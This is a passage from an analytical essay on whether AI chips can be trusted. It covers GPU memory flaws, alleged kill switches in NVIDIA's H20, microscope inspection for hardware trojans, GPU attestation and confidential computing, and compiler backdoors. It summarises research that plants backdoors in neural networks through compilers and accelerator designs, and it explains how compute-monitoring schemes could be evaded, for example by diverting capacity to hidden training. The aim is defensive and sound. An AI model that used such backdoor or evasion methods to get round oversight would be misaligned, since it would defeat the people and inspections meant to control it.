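Rowhammer is a weakness of the memory cells and would exist even if NVIDIA published all its firmware. LeftoverLocals affected closed systems from Apple and Qualcomm, but also AMD GPUs running the open-source Mesa driver. NVIDIA's GPUs, which are largely closed, did not leak. GPUBreach gained control of the host through weaknesses in NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver, whose source code is public. Seven vendors are too few for a statistical comparison, and they differ in much more than openness. But if secrecy were a major cause of flaws, the pattern would probably be clearer.

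Sorensen and Khlaaf blame vague specifications for some GPU flaws. They contrast the volumes of documentation for ordinary processors with the few short tables NVIDIA provides for its GPU instructions. Vague specifications are a plausible cause, since engineers who don't know which part of the system must erase the scratchpad may each leave it to someone else. However, a vendor could publish a precise specification and still keep its code closed.

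The claim that secrecy delayed this research rests mainly on researchers' accounts of their own work. Eleven years passed between the first Rowhammer paper on ordinary memory and GPUHammer. Lin and colleagues name two proprietary obstacles, the undisclosed layout of the graphics memory and its undisclosed defences. But they also had to overcome slower access and faster refresh, which are unrelated to secrecy, and fewer people had reason to study GPU memory before the AI boom. It is not known how much of the eleven-year gap was due to secrecy.

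Secrecy slows down attackers as well, which is the best argument for it. The GPUBreach team modified NVIDIA's open driver to find where the GPU stores its page tables, then reported its results to NVIDIA. An attacker could have done the same work and would not have reported it. Still, the delay is of doubtful benefit to customers, who relied on ECC between July 2025 and August 2026 without knowing how little of the memory's weakness researchers had found.

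Outsiders can find flaws despite secrecy, and NVIDIA credits many of them with finding vulnerabilities registered in 2026. Mistakes can also go unnoticed in published code. For example, the open-source Mesa driver erased the local memory on AMD GPUs after each program, but it did so in a separate step, so another program could run before the memory was erased.

The same mistake shows why source code matters for confirming repairs. Sorensen and Khlaaf could identify the line in Mesa and explain why erasing the memory did not protect it, and anyone can check whether a later version fixes the flaw. On Apple's devices, without source code, they could only observe whether data still leaked.

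Even with open firmware, customers could not check every repair. The built-in defences against Rowhammer are inside the memory chips, and GPUThor had to determine by experiment when the defences act. A customer with all of NVIDIA's source code would still need the memory maker's documentation to judge how well they work.

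## Hidden functions, and what it takes to show that a chip has none

As far as anyone knows, the flaws behind the memory attacks were accidents. A hidden function, by contrast, is built into a component on purpose and concealed from its users. Examples include a back door, which gives someone secret access or control, and a kill switch, which lets someone disable the chip remotely.

Accelerators can also contain other things that users don't know about or don't want:

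| | Built in on purpose? | Does the user know? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | No | Not until someone finds it | GPUs that left one program's data in local memory for the next |
| Undocumented feature | Yes | No, because the manual omits it | The scheduler registers that Bakita and Anderson learned to read |
| Disclosed control | Yes | Yes | Remote wipe on a phone, which the owner controls |
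| Hidden function | Yes | No, because somebody conceals it | A secret remote shutdown |

These categories depend partly on intent, which an inspection of the chip can't reveal. A programmer who wants a back door can leave out a security check, and whoever finds the gap will probably take it for a mistake. Whether the omission was deliberate hardly matters to the engineers who have to close the gap, but it matters a lot to a government deciding whether to keep buying from the vendor. Undocumented features can be ambiguous too. A factory needs test modes to examine new chips, but a test mode that still works in the finished product could let an outsider read the chip's memory.

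One demonstration is enough to prove that a chip has a hidden function. If a researcher publishes the signal that turns a GPU off, anyone who owns the same GPU model can try it. To prove that a chip has none, an auditor would need to know what the chip does for every input in every internal state. A chip with $n$ bits of internal storage has up to $2^n$ states. For one kilobyte, that is $2^{8192}$, a number with 2,467 digits. Nobody can test that many states, so the auditor has to study the design and reason about what it could do.

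### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

The H20 is a relatively low-powered AI chip that NVIDIA makes for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The US government restricted its sale in April 2025, and in July NVIDIA announced that sales would resume. Between those two events, TechRepublic reports, a bipartisan group of US lawmakers proposed that AI chips contain technology to verify their location.

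On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the CAC referred to "serious security issues" with NVIDIA's chips and mentioned the American proposal. It also said US AI experts had revealed that the chips had mature technologies for tracking, location and remote shutdown. Citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, the CAC asked NVIDIA to explain the H20's back-door risks and submit supporting documents. Such a summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

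NVIDIA denied the allegation the same evening. A spokesperson told the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that the chips had no back doors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. On 5 August the company's chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He was also addressing American policymakers, some of whom wanted to require kill switches.

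Reber mainly argues that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". He says hackers could find and use any backdoor, whoever it was meant for, so engineers should treat it as a vulnerability and remove it. His example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and he writes that the mere existence of the government's access undermined users' confidence. Reber also rejects the comparison between a kill switch in a chip's circuits and remote wipe on phones, because remote wipe is optional software that the owner controls, while the owner could not control the kill switch or remove it.

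This is a good argument against building back doors, but it is weaker as evidence that the H20 has none. It explains why NVIDIA wouldn't want one, but a company can still act against its own interests, for instance if a government orders it to. NVIDIA's executives might also not know about a function that an employee or supplier added. The post refers to "independent validation" as part of good product security, but it names no validator and contains no test results or design documents.

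The CAC's accusation was no easier to check. The statement, as TRT World quotes it, doesn't name the experts, describe a test or identify the part of the chip responsible. Its claim about tracking and shutdown is about NVIDIA's chips in general, not specifically the H20. An outsider testing an H20 would not know what signal to send or what response to look for. A recording of an H20 shutting down on command, with instructions for repeating it, would have been strong evidence. NVIDIA could not have answered with a similar demonstration, because no demonstration can show that a chip never does something. It would have had to open its designs and firmware to examiners, and everyone else would have had to trust the examiners.

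Later events don't show who was right. In December 2025 President Trump allowed NVIDIA to sell China the more powerful H200, in return for a 25% cut for the US government. A few weeks later China restricted H200 imports to special circumstances such as university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists security concerns, support for domestic chipmakers and bargaining with Washington as possible motives. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that NVIDIA is selling only small amounts of H200s to China and that Beijing has been slow to approve purchases. China could have had commercial reasons for the restrictions and slow approvals even if it believed NVIDIA's denial.

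### Where a hidden function could be

| Place | Who could add it | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Whoever writes or distributes the compiler | The compiler's source code and the means to rebuild it |
| Firmware | The vendor, or someone who has its signing key | The firmware's source code and the means to rebuild it |
| Chip design | The vendor's engineers, or suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks and design software | The design in a form that engineers can read |
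| Fabrication | Someone who can alter the design files on their way to the factory or inside it | The final layout and samples of the chip |

Researchers have demonstrated back doors in AI systems at several of these places. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a back door to a neural network even when the training data and original model are clean. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) showed that even an official, unmodified compiler can turn a specially prepared model that passes back-door checks into one with a working back door. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) put a back door into a commercial accelerator design that made a traffic-sign system mistake stop signs for right-of-way signs.

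These research demonstrations show that an audit of the model alone is not enough, though they don't show that any product on sale has such a back door. As in the GPUBreach attack, the model in the experiment by Warnecke and colleagues stayed unchanged outside the accelerator, so checking its weights there would have revealed nothing. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some back doors can be found reliably only at the stage where somebody inserted them. They therefore want assurance about the origin of every part, including the data, the model architecture, the compiler and the hardware specification. Ken Thompson raised the problem of untrustworthy compilers in 1984.

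Firmware would probably be the most convenient place for a vendor to hide a remote shutdown. The vendor can sign a new version at any time, so it could add the function in one update and remove it in the next.

A hidden function in the chip's design is harder to find. Engineers can normally look for tampering by comparing a suspect circuit with one they know is clean, but Warnecke and colleagues point out that no clean version exists if the designer or a supplier added the function. Mathematical proofs about the circuit don't help either if the suspect carries them out. The auditor then has to reverse engineer the circuit and look for anything malicious, which is difficult even for specialists.

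Most chip designers send their files to a separate company for manufacturing. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, note that a single person with access to these files could alter them without the rest of the factory knowing. Designers can arrange a layout to make tampering harder. In the exercise described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with 23 chip designers defended layouts for a modern manufacturing process against three attackers. Even highly optimized layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

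### Comparing a finished chip with its design

A factory builds a chip in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the metal wiring above them. Much of the logic consists of standard cells, which are ready-made groups of transistors that each perform a simple operation, such as inverting a signal. The layout file specifies the type and position of every cell. To compare a finished chip with this file, a laboratory proceeds as follows:

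1. Technicians grind and etch the chip until its lowest layers are exposed.
2. A scanning electron microscope takes thousands of pictures, and software joins them together.
3. The analysts align the layout file with the combined picture.
4. Software compares each cell with the normal appearance of its type, and people examine the cells that don't match.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how Endres Puschner and colleagues tested this method on four chips in 2023. The chips had feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Feature size is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. One of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed the chips, so the team had the layout files. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the files instead. The others then searched for differences between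 the chips and the files without knowing what or where they were.

They found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells, out of more than 1.5 million.

Dorschel and colleagues later analysed the same pictures with a new method. It compares the positions of vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright spots, and averages many examples of each cell type to remove noise. The table covers the 24 changes in which one type of cell replaced another, six on each chip:

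| Feature size | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found with the new method | False alarms with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method raised many false alarms at 65 nanometres because it mistook bright spots in the pictures for vias. It found every replaced cell, but Moos had not chosen cells that looked alike, which a well-informed attacker would do.

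Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions, scoring each pair by the share of vias that coincide. A pair with 12 matching vias out of 16 scores 0.75. The average was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28-nanometre chip. Five pairs on the 28-nanometre chip had identical via patterns, compared with one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometres and none at 65. Sharper images of the vias would not help to distinguish these pairs. In the layout of a small processor, swapping two or three lookalike cells was enough to remove the barrier that keeps ordinary programs away from the operating system's data. The researchers did not manufacture the altered processor.

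As a remedy, designers can avoid the cells that have lookalikes, so that any swap would have to involve cells that look different. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine cell types from their 28-nanometre design, its area grew by 0.013%, and the penalties in speed and power were also below 0.05%. Only the chip's designer can take this precaution, and only before manufacturing, but a large customer could ask whether the designer has done so.

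### Why this doesn't yet work for a leading AI chip

A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and is several generations denser than the 28-nanometre chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as circuits shrink, although they have examined only one set of cells at 28 nanometres.

Suppose an AI chip contains a billion standard cells. At the 2023 rate of about one false alarm per 3,000 cells, the software would flag about 330,000 unaltered cells. If an analyst needed one minute for each, checking them would take about 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. The laboratory would also need millions of pictures, at a higher resolution than before. This would be expensive, but a government could probably afford it.

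More money would not get a laboratory the layout file, which the chipmaker and the factory keep confidential. Without the file, the laboratory could compare several samples of the chip. This might reveal a sample that differs from the rest, but it would not reveal a change that all of them share.

The inspection also destroys the chip, so an inspector has to draw conclusions about a fleet from a few samples. The arithmetic is the same as for clean tests, with chips instead of queries. If ten chips picked at random are clean, the inspector can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of the fleet are altered. To lower that limit to 1%, the inspector would have to destroy about 300 chips and find them all clean. Both figures assume that the inspection never misses an alteration.

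If an attacker changed the masks, the templates from which the factory prints each layer, inspecting a single chip can reveal the change, because every chip printed from those masks has it. Sampling is nearly useless if the attacker instead slips one altered chip into a delivery of 10,000, because ten samples would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it.

Non-destructive methods could in theory check every chip. X-ray tomography has produced detailed three-dimensional pictures of intact chips, but it needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Infrared imaging doesn't need a synchrotron, but its resolution is limited. In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues still considered destructive imaging more realistic.

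Even perfect pictures of the cells could not rule out every hidden function. An attacker inside the factory could change the chemical treatment of the silicon, which alters how a transistor behaves without visibly changing its shape. Special microscopy can reveal some of these changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult across an entire chip. The pictures also don't show the firmware that the driver loads later, and the memory chips in the accelerator's package would need separate inspection.

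### How much confidence is possible, and for whom

How reassuring a clean inspection is depends on how likely it was to find a hidden function if there was one. Call this probability $d$, and let $p$ be the probability that the inspector assigned to a hidden function beforehand. After a clean result, by Bayes' rule, the probability is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

A customer who sees a 1% chance that a chip has a hidden function, and trusts the inspection to catch nine in ten, should lower that estimate to about 0.1% if the inspection finds nothing. A rival government that starts at 50% would still be at 9% after the same inspection, which may be too high for a military system. If the detection probability $d$ is close to zero, as it is for random tests against a long secret trigger, finding nothing should hardly change either estimate. Nobody knows $d$ for an attacker who has studied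 the inspection method, so the formula makes the problem look simpler than it is.

The chipmaker is in the best position to check for hidden functions. It has the layout, can spare samples and can avoid lookalike cells, so it could become fairly confident that the factory built the chip as designed. It would need a separate review to rule out a function that its own engineers or suppliers had added to the design. Neither check would do much to convince a foreign government that suspects the chipmaker itself.

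That government could reverse engineer samples in its own laboratories, but without the design files, finding nothing would be weak evidence that the chips have no hidden functions. With the files, it could search far more thoroughly, provided it could check that they match the chips it had bought.

A large operator that can't inspect the chip can still make some hidden functions harder to use. A tracker has to send a message out, and a remote shutdown normally depends on a message coming in. An operator that controls the network can block or record much of this traffic. A command disguised as ordinary input could still get through, and a shutdown on a preset date would need no message. The operator can therefore give better evidence that nobody can easily switch off the chips over its network than that the chips have no kill switch.

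A hospital can do little of this itself. It relies on the vendor's denial, the vendor's commercial interest in keeping its word, and the chance that one of the many other users would notice a problem. Those are decent reasons to trust the chip for a hospital that no government is likely to target. They are much weaker for a foreign defence ministry, because an attacker could keep a hidden function unused until a war.

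## Attestation: what a signed report from the chip proves

In attestation, a chip provides a signed report on its firmware and settings, and a program called a verifier compares the report with values that the vendor has published. Unlike inspection under a microscope, this can be done on every chip in a data centre, as often as anyone wants.

On NVIDIA's H100, attestation is part of confidential computing, which also requires an AMD or Intel processor that can run a confidential virtual machine (confidential VM). The processor encrypts the VM's memory so that the host's administrators can't read it, and issues a separate report on the software the VM started with. The verifier that checks the GPU's report runs inside the VM, which should not send the GPU private data until the check succeeds.

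### From a fused key to matching hashes

NVIDIA fuses a secret key into each GPU during manufacturing. Every GPU has a different key, and nobody can change it later. Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM and Ohio State University, intercepted the attestation of an H100 and describe these steps:

1. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements, which are hashes of its firmware, to derive an attestation key. Different firmware would give a different key.
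2. The verifier collects five certificates, each of which ties a public key to its owner. The GPU supplies one for the attestation key and one for its own identity. The driver supplies the other three, for the NVIDIA unit that provisions the chips, for the GPU model, and for NVIDIA's root key. Each key vouches for the one below it, and the root certificate vouches for itself.
3. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because an attacker who controlled the driver could have supplied a false one. It checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
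4. The verifier requests the report and checks its signature. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and firmware.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions. NVIDIA signs these files too, and the verifier checks the signatures through a separate chain of certificates.
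6. The verifier compares every record with the reference values. If one differs, the GPU is not in the expected state. If all of them match, the user can release the GPU for work.

The verifier also sends the GPU a random number, which the GPU must include in the signed report, as Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) explain in *ENCLAVEX*. Without this number, an attacker could present an old report as a new one.

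WhatsApp's message summaries depend on this procedure. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the company downloads NVIDIA's reference values in advance, and each VM compares its GPU's report with them as it starts. The VM accepts only the firmware versions that Meta uses in its data centres, so it would reject an outdated version even if NVIDIA once approved it. If any check fails, the VM shuts down.

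### What a match proves

A match is good evidence that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running firmware and settings that NVIDIA approved, but it doesn't show what the firmware does. If an NVIDIA engineer had put a back door into an official release, NVIDIA's reference file would contain the hash of the backdoored firmware, and every GPU with that release would match. In the earlier formula for a clean inspection, the chance $d$ of catching the problem is close to 1 for firmware that an outsider has altered, but zero for a hidden function in an approved release.

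A match is not evidence that the chip calculates correctly either. An H100 that passes attestation still adds 8-bit numbers with the limited precision that DeepSeek noticed. A GPU with a worn multiplier would presumably send the same hashes as an undamaged one, because the hashes cover firmware and settings, not the condition of the circuits.

The verifier also relies on NVIDIA at nearly every step. NVIDIA fuses the key, runs the root of the certificate chain, answers queries about revoked certificates, signs the firmware and publishes the reference values. This helps a customer who worries about a dishonest cloud operator, because the operator controls none of these things. But a customer who distrusts NVIDIA gets no independent evidence.

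### Looking inside the H100's confidential mode

To judge what the approved firmware does, somebody has to study it. Gu and colleagues attempted this for the H100's confidential mode and presented the results at the MLSys conference in 2026. They describe three obstacles:

- NVIDIA publishes overviews but leaves many technical details undefined. Its patents contain more, in broad legal language that covers many possible designs.
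- Most of the components involved are closed.
- The system is complex, because NVIDIA added protection on top of older software. Data moves between the processor and the GPU along several paths, each with its own format and mechanism.

The researchers modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record each request to the GPU's control processors. They observed closed parts, such as the CUDA runtime, indirectly by loading modified versions of supporting libraries. They then compared their observations with the patents. They found that the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.

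One experiment tested the firewall that is supposed to hide the GPU's control registers from the host in confidential mode. A program read the entire 16-megabyte address range of these registers, four bytes at a time, which came to about 4.2 million positions:

| Result of reading a position | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 positions) |
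| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall hides most of the registers. The 1,042 remaining positions may well be harmless, since the host needs some registers to manage the GPU, but the researchers couldn't tell without a specification. They asked NVIDIA what these registers do and why GPU management needs them. More than 1,042 positions may be readable, because a readable register can contain zero. The program only read the registers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a malicious host could change them.

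The researchers also examined the traffic between the confidential VM and the GPU. It passes through shared memory that the host can read and alter, so the sender has to encrypt or sign anything sensitive first. They identified six data paths:

| Path | What it carries | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | The driver's commands and the replies | Contents encrypted, but a malicious host can follow the status of commands and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop them |
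| Memory transfers through the same processor | Data that the driver copies to or from the GPU | Contents encrypted, but the timing may reveal the size of a transfer |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | Contents encrypted, but the host can see that a fault has occurred |
| Unified memory | Operations on the address space that processor and GPU share | Most of it protected, but some control data exposed. Signatures on the commands may prevent misuse |
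| Memory erasure | Commands to wipe memory that a program has released | Commands signed but readable, and the host could tamper with the signal that the erasure is complete |
| CUDA | User data, model weights, GPU programs and their settings | Unknown |

On the five paths the researchers could assess, the weaknesses concern timing, status and control signals more than the data itself. The CUDA path carries the prompts and the model, which customers most want to protect, but the researchers couldn't classify it because the CUDA runtime and the user-mode driver are closed. They saw the user-mode driver fetch encryption keys, which suggests that it encrypts its traffic, but they couldn't see how it used the keys. They call their description of what CUDA must encrypt "reasoned speculation".

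The study covers a single H100 with particular driver versions. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA, which may have changed some of this since. But the weaknesses were in NVIDIA's own unmodified software, so attestation would not have revealed them.

### What the measurements leave out

Some people hope that governments could use confidential computing, which runs software in a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE), to check compliance with AI agreements. A data centre would have to prove, for instance, that its chips run only permitted models with the required safeguards. Gloria Z examined this idea in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She is broadly in favour but considers hardware auditability the biggest problem. Without it, in her view, the technology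 has "only shifted trust to the hardware vendors".

A report is also useful only if its measurements cover everything that can change the system's behaviour. Gloria Z thinks gaps in this coverage are perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail, because an attacker who finds one doesn't have to break any cryptography. Her main evidence is the second WhatsApp audit, for which Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) records 12 weeks of work. Trail of Bits explained four of the 28 findings in detail. They concern the confidential VM and its AMD processor, not the GPU:

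- The VM loaded some settings after the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run other code inside the protected area, and the report would still have matched.
- The measurement omitted the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A malicious host could have supplied false tables and gained access to messages or keys in the VM's memory.
- WhatsApp's app relied on the patch level that the processor's firmware reported about itself. Compromised old firmware could have posed as the latest version.
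- The report contained no random number from the user's phone. An attacker who broke into one protected machine once could have kept using its report and keys to impersonate the service.

Meta now restricts the settings to safe values, verifies the hardware tables during startup, reads the patch level from a certificate signed by AMD, and includes a random number from the phone in each report. Before launch, it fixed 16 of the 28 issues fully and four partially. It did not fix the other eight, which were minor or informational, and published its reasons.

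Trail of Bits regards these as mistakes in the implementation, not flaws in the idea of attestation, and expects other companies to make similar ones. The mistakes Trail of Bits found were in Meta's code, not in the closed parts, and it could find them because it had access to the system. It is harder to judge whether the GPU's 64 records leave anything out, because an auditor would need to know everything that influences the closed firmware.

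Even a complete measurement at startup may not describe the system later. Gloria Z points out that an attacker who takes over the VM's operating system could replace a library at runtime. A hash is also of limited use to outsiders who can't connect it to readable source code through a reproducible build. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress on reproducible builds but that full reproducibility remained difficult.

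### Keys in the vendor's hands

A remote verifier cannot inspect the GPU and relies on signatures. Anyone who could use NVIDIA's certificate keys could therefore certify a GPU that does not exist and sign a report with any measurements they chose. The verifier would still find five valid certificates and 64 matching hashes. Gloria Z calls this the hardest part of the technology to accept.

Key theft is a remote danger for a hospital, because the thief would need some of NVIDIA's best-protected secrets and would probably use them on a more valuable target. But the keys become more worth stealing as more depends on the reports, so a government that relies on attestation to check a rival has to consider that the rival might steal the keys or put pressure on the company that holds them.

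Several measures would reduce the danger. A system could require signatures from more than one company, so a thief would need several keys. An operator can also publish a list of its machines, which should make an invented one easier to notice. According to Trail of Bits, Meta now publishes the identities of its authorized hosts in external logs. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions, circuits that derive a chip's identity from tiny random differences between chips, so the vendor doesn't choose the key. Somebody would still have to record which identity belongs to which genuine chip. Open designs for roots of trust would let outsiders examine the circuit that holds a key, but not find out who has a copy of the key.

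### Accounting for the rest of the chip's work

Attestation covers one VM and the GPU attached to it at the time. In a typical installation, one VM gets the entire GPU. The host can later assign the GPU to another VM with different software, so a report is not evidence of what the GPU did at other times.

This is no problem for someone who wants to protect one conversation. For an inspector who wants to know that nobody is secretly training a model, Gloria Z describes it as "the gaping hole in this plan". She gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second, that diverts 1% of its capacity. She estimates that the hidden work would reach $10^{24}$ operations, a threshold in a treaty proposed by MIRI, in about 100 days. The exact figure is

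$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.01 \times 10{,}000 \times 10^{15}} = 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 116 \text{ days}.$$

Her rough estimate is therefore about right if the diverted GPUs run at full speed. Real training is slower, and at half that speed it would take about 230 days. Inspectors would still have to account for all but about 0.3% of the data centre's capacity to make sure that hidden work at full speed stayed below the threshold for a year. Attestation can't provide that accounting, so they would need other evidence, such as measurements of power use.

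Gloria Z sorts the obstacles by difficulty. She thinks engineers can deal with software bugs, incomplete measurements and outdated versions through patient testing. Reproducible builds and open chip designs also have known solutions, but need money and support from industry. She sees no settled design for control of the keys or a complete count of the work.

### Attackers with access to the server

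In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that someone with physical access to a server can undermine attestation reports. According to SecurityWeek, these include reports from NVIDIA GPUs. Intel replied in a notice also titled *TEE.fail* (2025) that its technology is still not meant to prevent such physical attacks. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announced no plans for a fix.

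The vendors are consistent, since they had excluded such attacks before. But many customers use confidential computing because they don't trust the company that runs the servers, and that company has physical access to the hardware. Cameras and locked cages can stop a single dishonest employee, but they do little against an operator that wants to cheat or a government that controls the operator. Under a treaty, the inspected party would have the same access, because it would own the chips.

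WhatsApp's users are in this position to some extent, because Meta operates the servers that process their messages. The system uses the AMD technology that AMD's notice refers to, and Trail of Bits reports that Meta had to add its own controls on which processors to trust. Meta also notes that the H100 GPU doesn't encrypt the memory inside its package or its links to other GPUs. Meta considers the risk lower because of the packaging and the high speed of these connections, and because no commercial equipment exists for intercepting the links. These are reasonable arguments that an attack would be difficult, but they offer weaker protection than encryption, and better equipment could invalidate them.

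### Why companies use attestation anyway

Without attestation, a cloud customer has only the operator's word for which firmware a GPU runs. Attestation normally prevents an administrator who loads altered firmware from getting a matching report, and a program detects the mismatch automatically. The check also covers the specific machine that will handle the data. WhatsApp's app runs its checks before it sends a message, and compares the measurements of Meta's software with a public log that another company keeps. To run a different version, Meta would have to publish a log entry that researchers could find.

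Attestation is much more practical than the alternatives. Cryptographers can prove mathematically which model produced an answer, but Gloria Z notes that this slows the model by several orders of magnitude. Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services that rely on attestation. She argues that such products give companies a commercial reason to fix the remaining problems, although she expects them to care less about defending against attackers as powerful as a state.

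Confidential computing used to have a reputation for being slow. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on the same machine with the protection on and off. The machine had eight B200s, GPUs of the generation after the H100:

| Work | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|
| Answering questions on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
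| Answering questions on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Answering questions on four GPUs, adapted software | About 1.5% |
| Answering questions on eight GPUs, adapted software | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The arithmetic itself hardly slows down. Most of the cost on a single GPU arises because the processor has to encrypt each instruction to start a piece of work, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, a program issued about 185 such instructions every time the model produced its next tokens, so the expected delay was

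$$185 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.2\ \text{ms}.$$

Protection added a measured 2.28 milliseconds to a step that took 4.51 without it. Bundling many instructions into one avoids most of this delay. Standard software can also lose time because protection makes it wait while it copies each token back from the GPU. Moving the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all of that loss. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds a delay that better software can reduce but not remove. In a series of single runs on eight GPUs, the loss fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens to about 1% for 2,048 tokens.

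Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, a company that probably benefits from low figures, but they also publish unfavourable ones. Schambach and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown on an H200, a GPU of the H100's generation. Throughput was 35% to 63% lower than on an unprotected machine, depending on how many requests the GPU processed together. They used a small model, short answers and different software, so the gap between the two studies doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the newer chip. A buyer should therefore ask for measurements with the software it plans to use.

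Neither study tested whether the protection withstands attacks. Confidential mode also makes the GPU harder for auditors to observe. It switches off NVIDIA's tools for tracing GPU programs and for precise timing, because an attacker could use them to learn about protected data.

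## Confidential inspection and certification by outside assessors

A matching attestation report shows that a GPU runs firmware its vendor approved, but learning what the firmware does requires examining it. A vendor that won't publish its source code or design files can still show them to an assessor who signs a confidentiality agreement. The assessor then gives the vendor a detailed report, and everyone else gets a certificate, a short summary, or only confirmation that a review took place.

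People who rely on a confidential certification see none of the evidence behind it, so they have to assume that the assessor was skilled enough to find serious flaws and free to report them. They also need to know what the review covered, because a review of a chip's startup code provides no evidence about its driver. Independence is the biggest difficulty, because the vendor usually chooses and pays the assessor, who may hope for more work. But an assessor that approves bad products risks its reputation if someone later discovers the flaws.

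### Four links between source code and chip

Chips run binaries, so a review of source code is useful only if the auditor can connect that code to the chip in the server. This takes four steps:

| What the auditor must establish | How to check it | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewed source code is complete | Try to build the whole product from it | The vendor supplied only part of the code |
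| The binary comes from this source code | Build it independently and compare | The vendor built it from another version, or the compiler added something |
| The vendor signed this binary | Compare its hash with that of the signed file | The vendor signed a different build |
| The chip runs this binary | Attestation | The measurements leave something out |

The second step is easy if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone can turn the same source code into an identical binary. But many build processes produce a slightly different binary each time, for example because a tool records the date or the name of a folder. The vendor has to remove such variations, and the auditor needs the same versions of the tools as the vendor.

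An auditor who compares their own build of the software with the vendor's would have to explain every difference, even if the two were nearly identical. NVIDIA once released 62 MB of GPU firmware for Linux. If two builds of a package that size matched in 99.9% of their bytes, 62,000 bytes would still differ, and a back door can be much smaller than that.

### A compiler that hides its own back door

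Even an exact match can mislead if the vendor and the auditor use the same corrupted compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the extreme case in 1984. In his example, an attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a back door to every login program it compiles. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this change, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles its own source code. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the original source code. The source code of both the compiler and the login program is now clean, but the compiler still adds the back door, and so does every new version of the compiler built with it.

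David A. Wheeler's answer to Thompson is to bring in a second compiler of independent origin. Let $C(s)$ be the binary that compiler $C$ produces from source code $s$. The suspect compiler is $A$, its source code is $s$, and the second compiler is $T$. The auditor compiles $s$ twice:

$$X = T(s), \qquad Y = X(s).$$

$X$ and $A$ contain different instructions because different compilers produced them. If both are clean, they still do the same thing, since both are translations of $s$. Given the same input, they should produce the same output, so $Y$ should equal $A(s)$. A clean compiler that was built with itself also reproduces itself, so $A(s) = A$. The auditor can therefore compare $Y$ with $A$ bit by bit. A difference means tampering or a build that isn't reproducible. If they match, $A$ is a faithful translation of $s$, unless $T$ contains the same trick. $T$ can be slow or have other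 faults, as long as they don't affect this translation.

The method doesn't find a back door written openly in $s$, so somebody still has to read the code. It also requires the compiler's source code, which NVIDIA keeps closed for most of its compiler tools, so only an assessor with confidential access could use the method on those tools.

### Huawei's source code in Banbury

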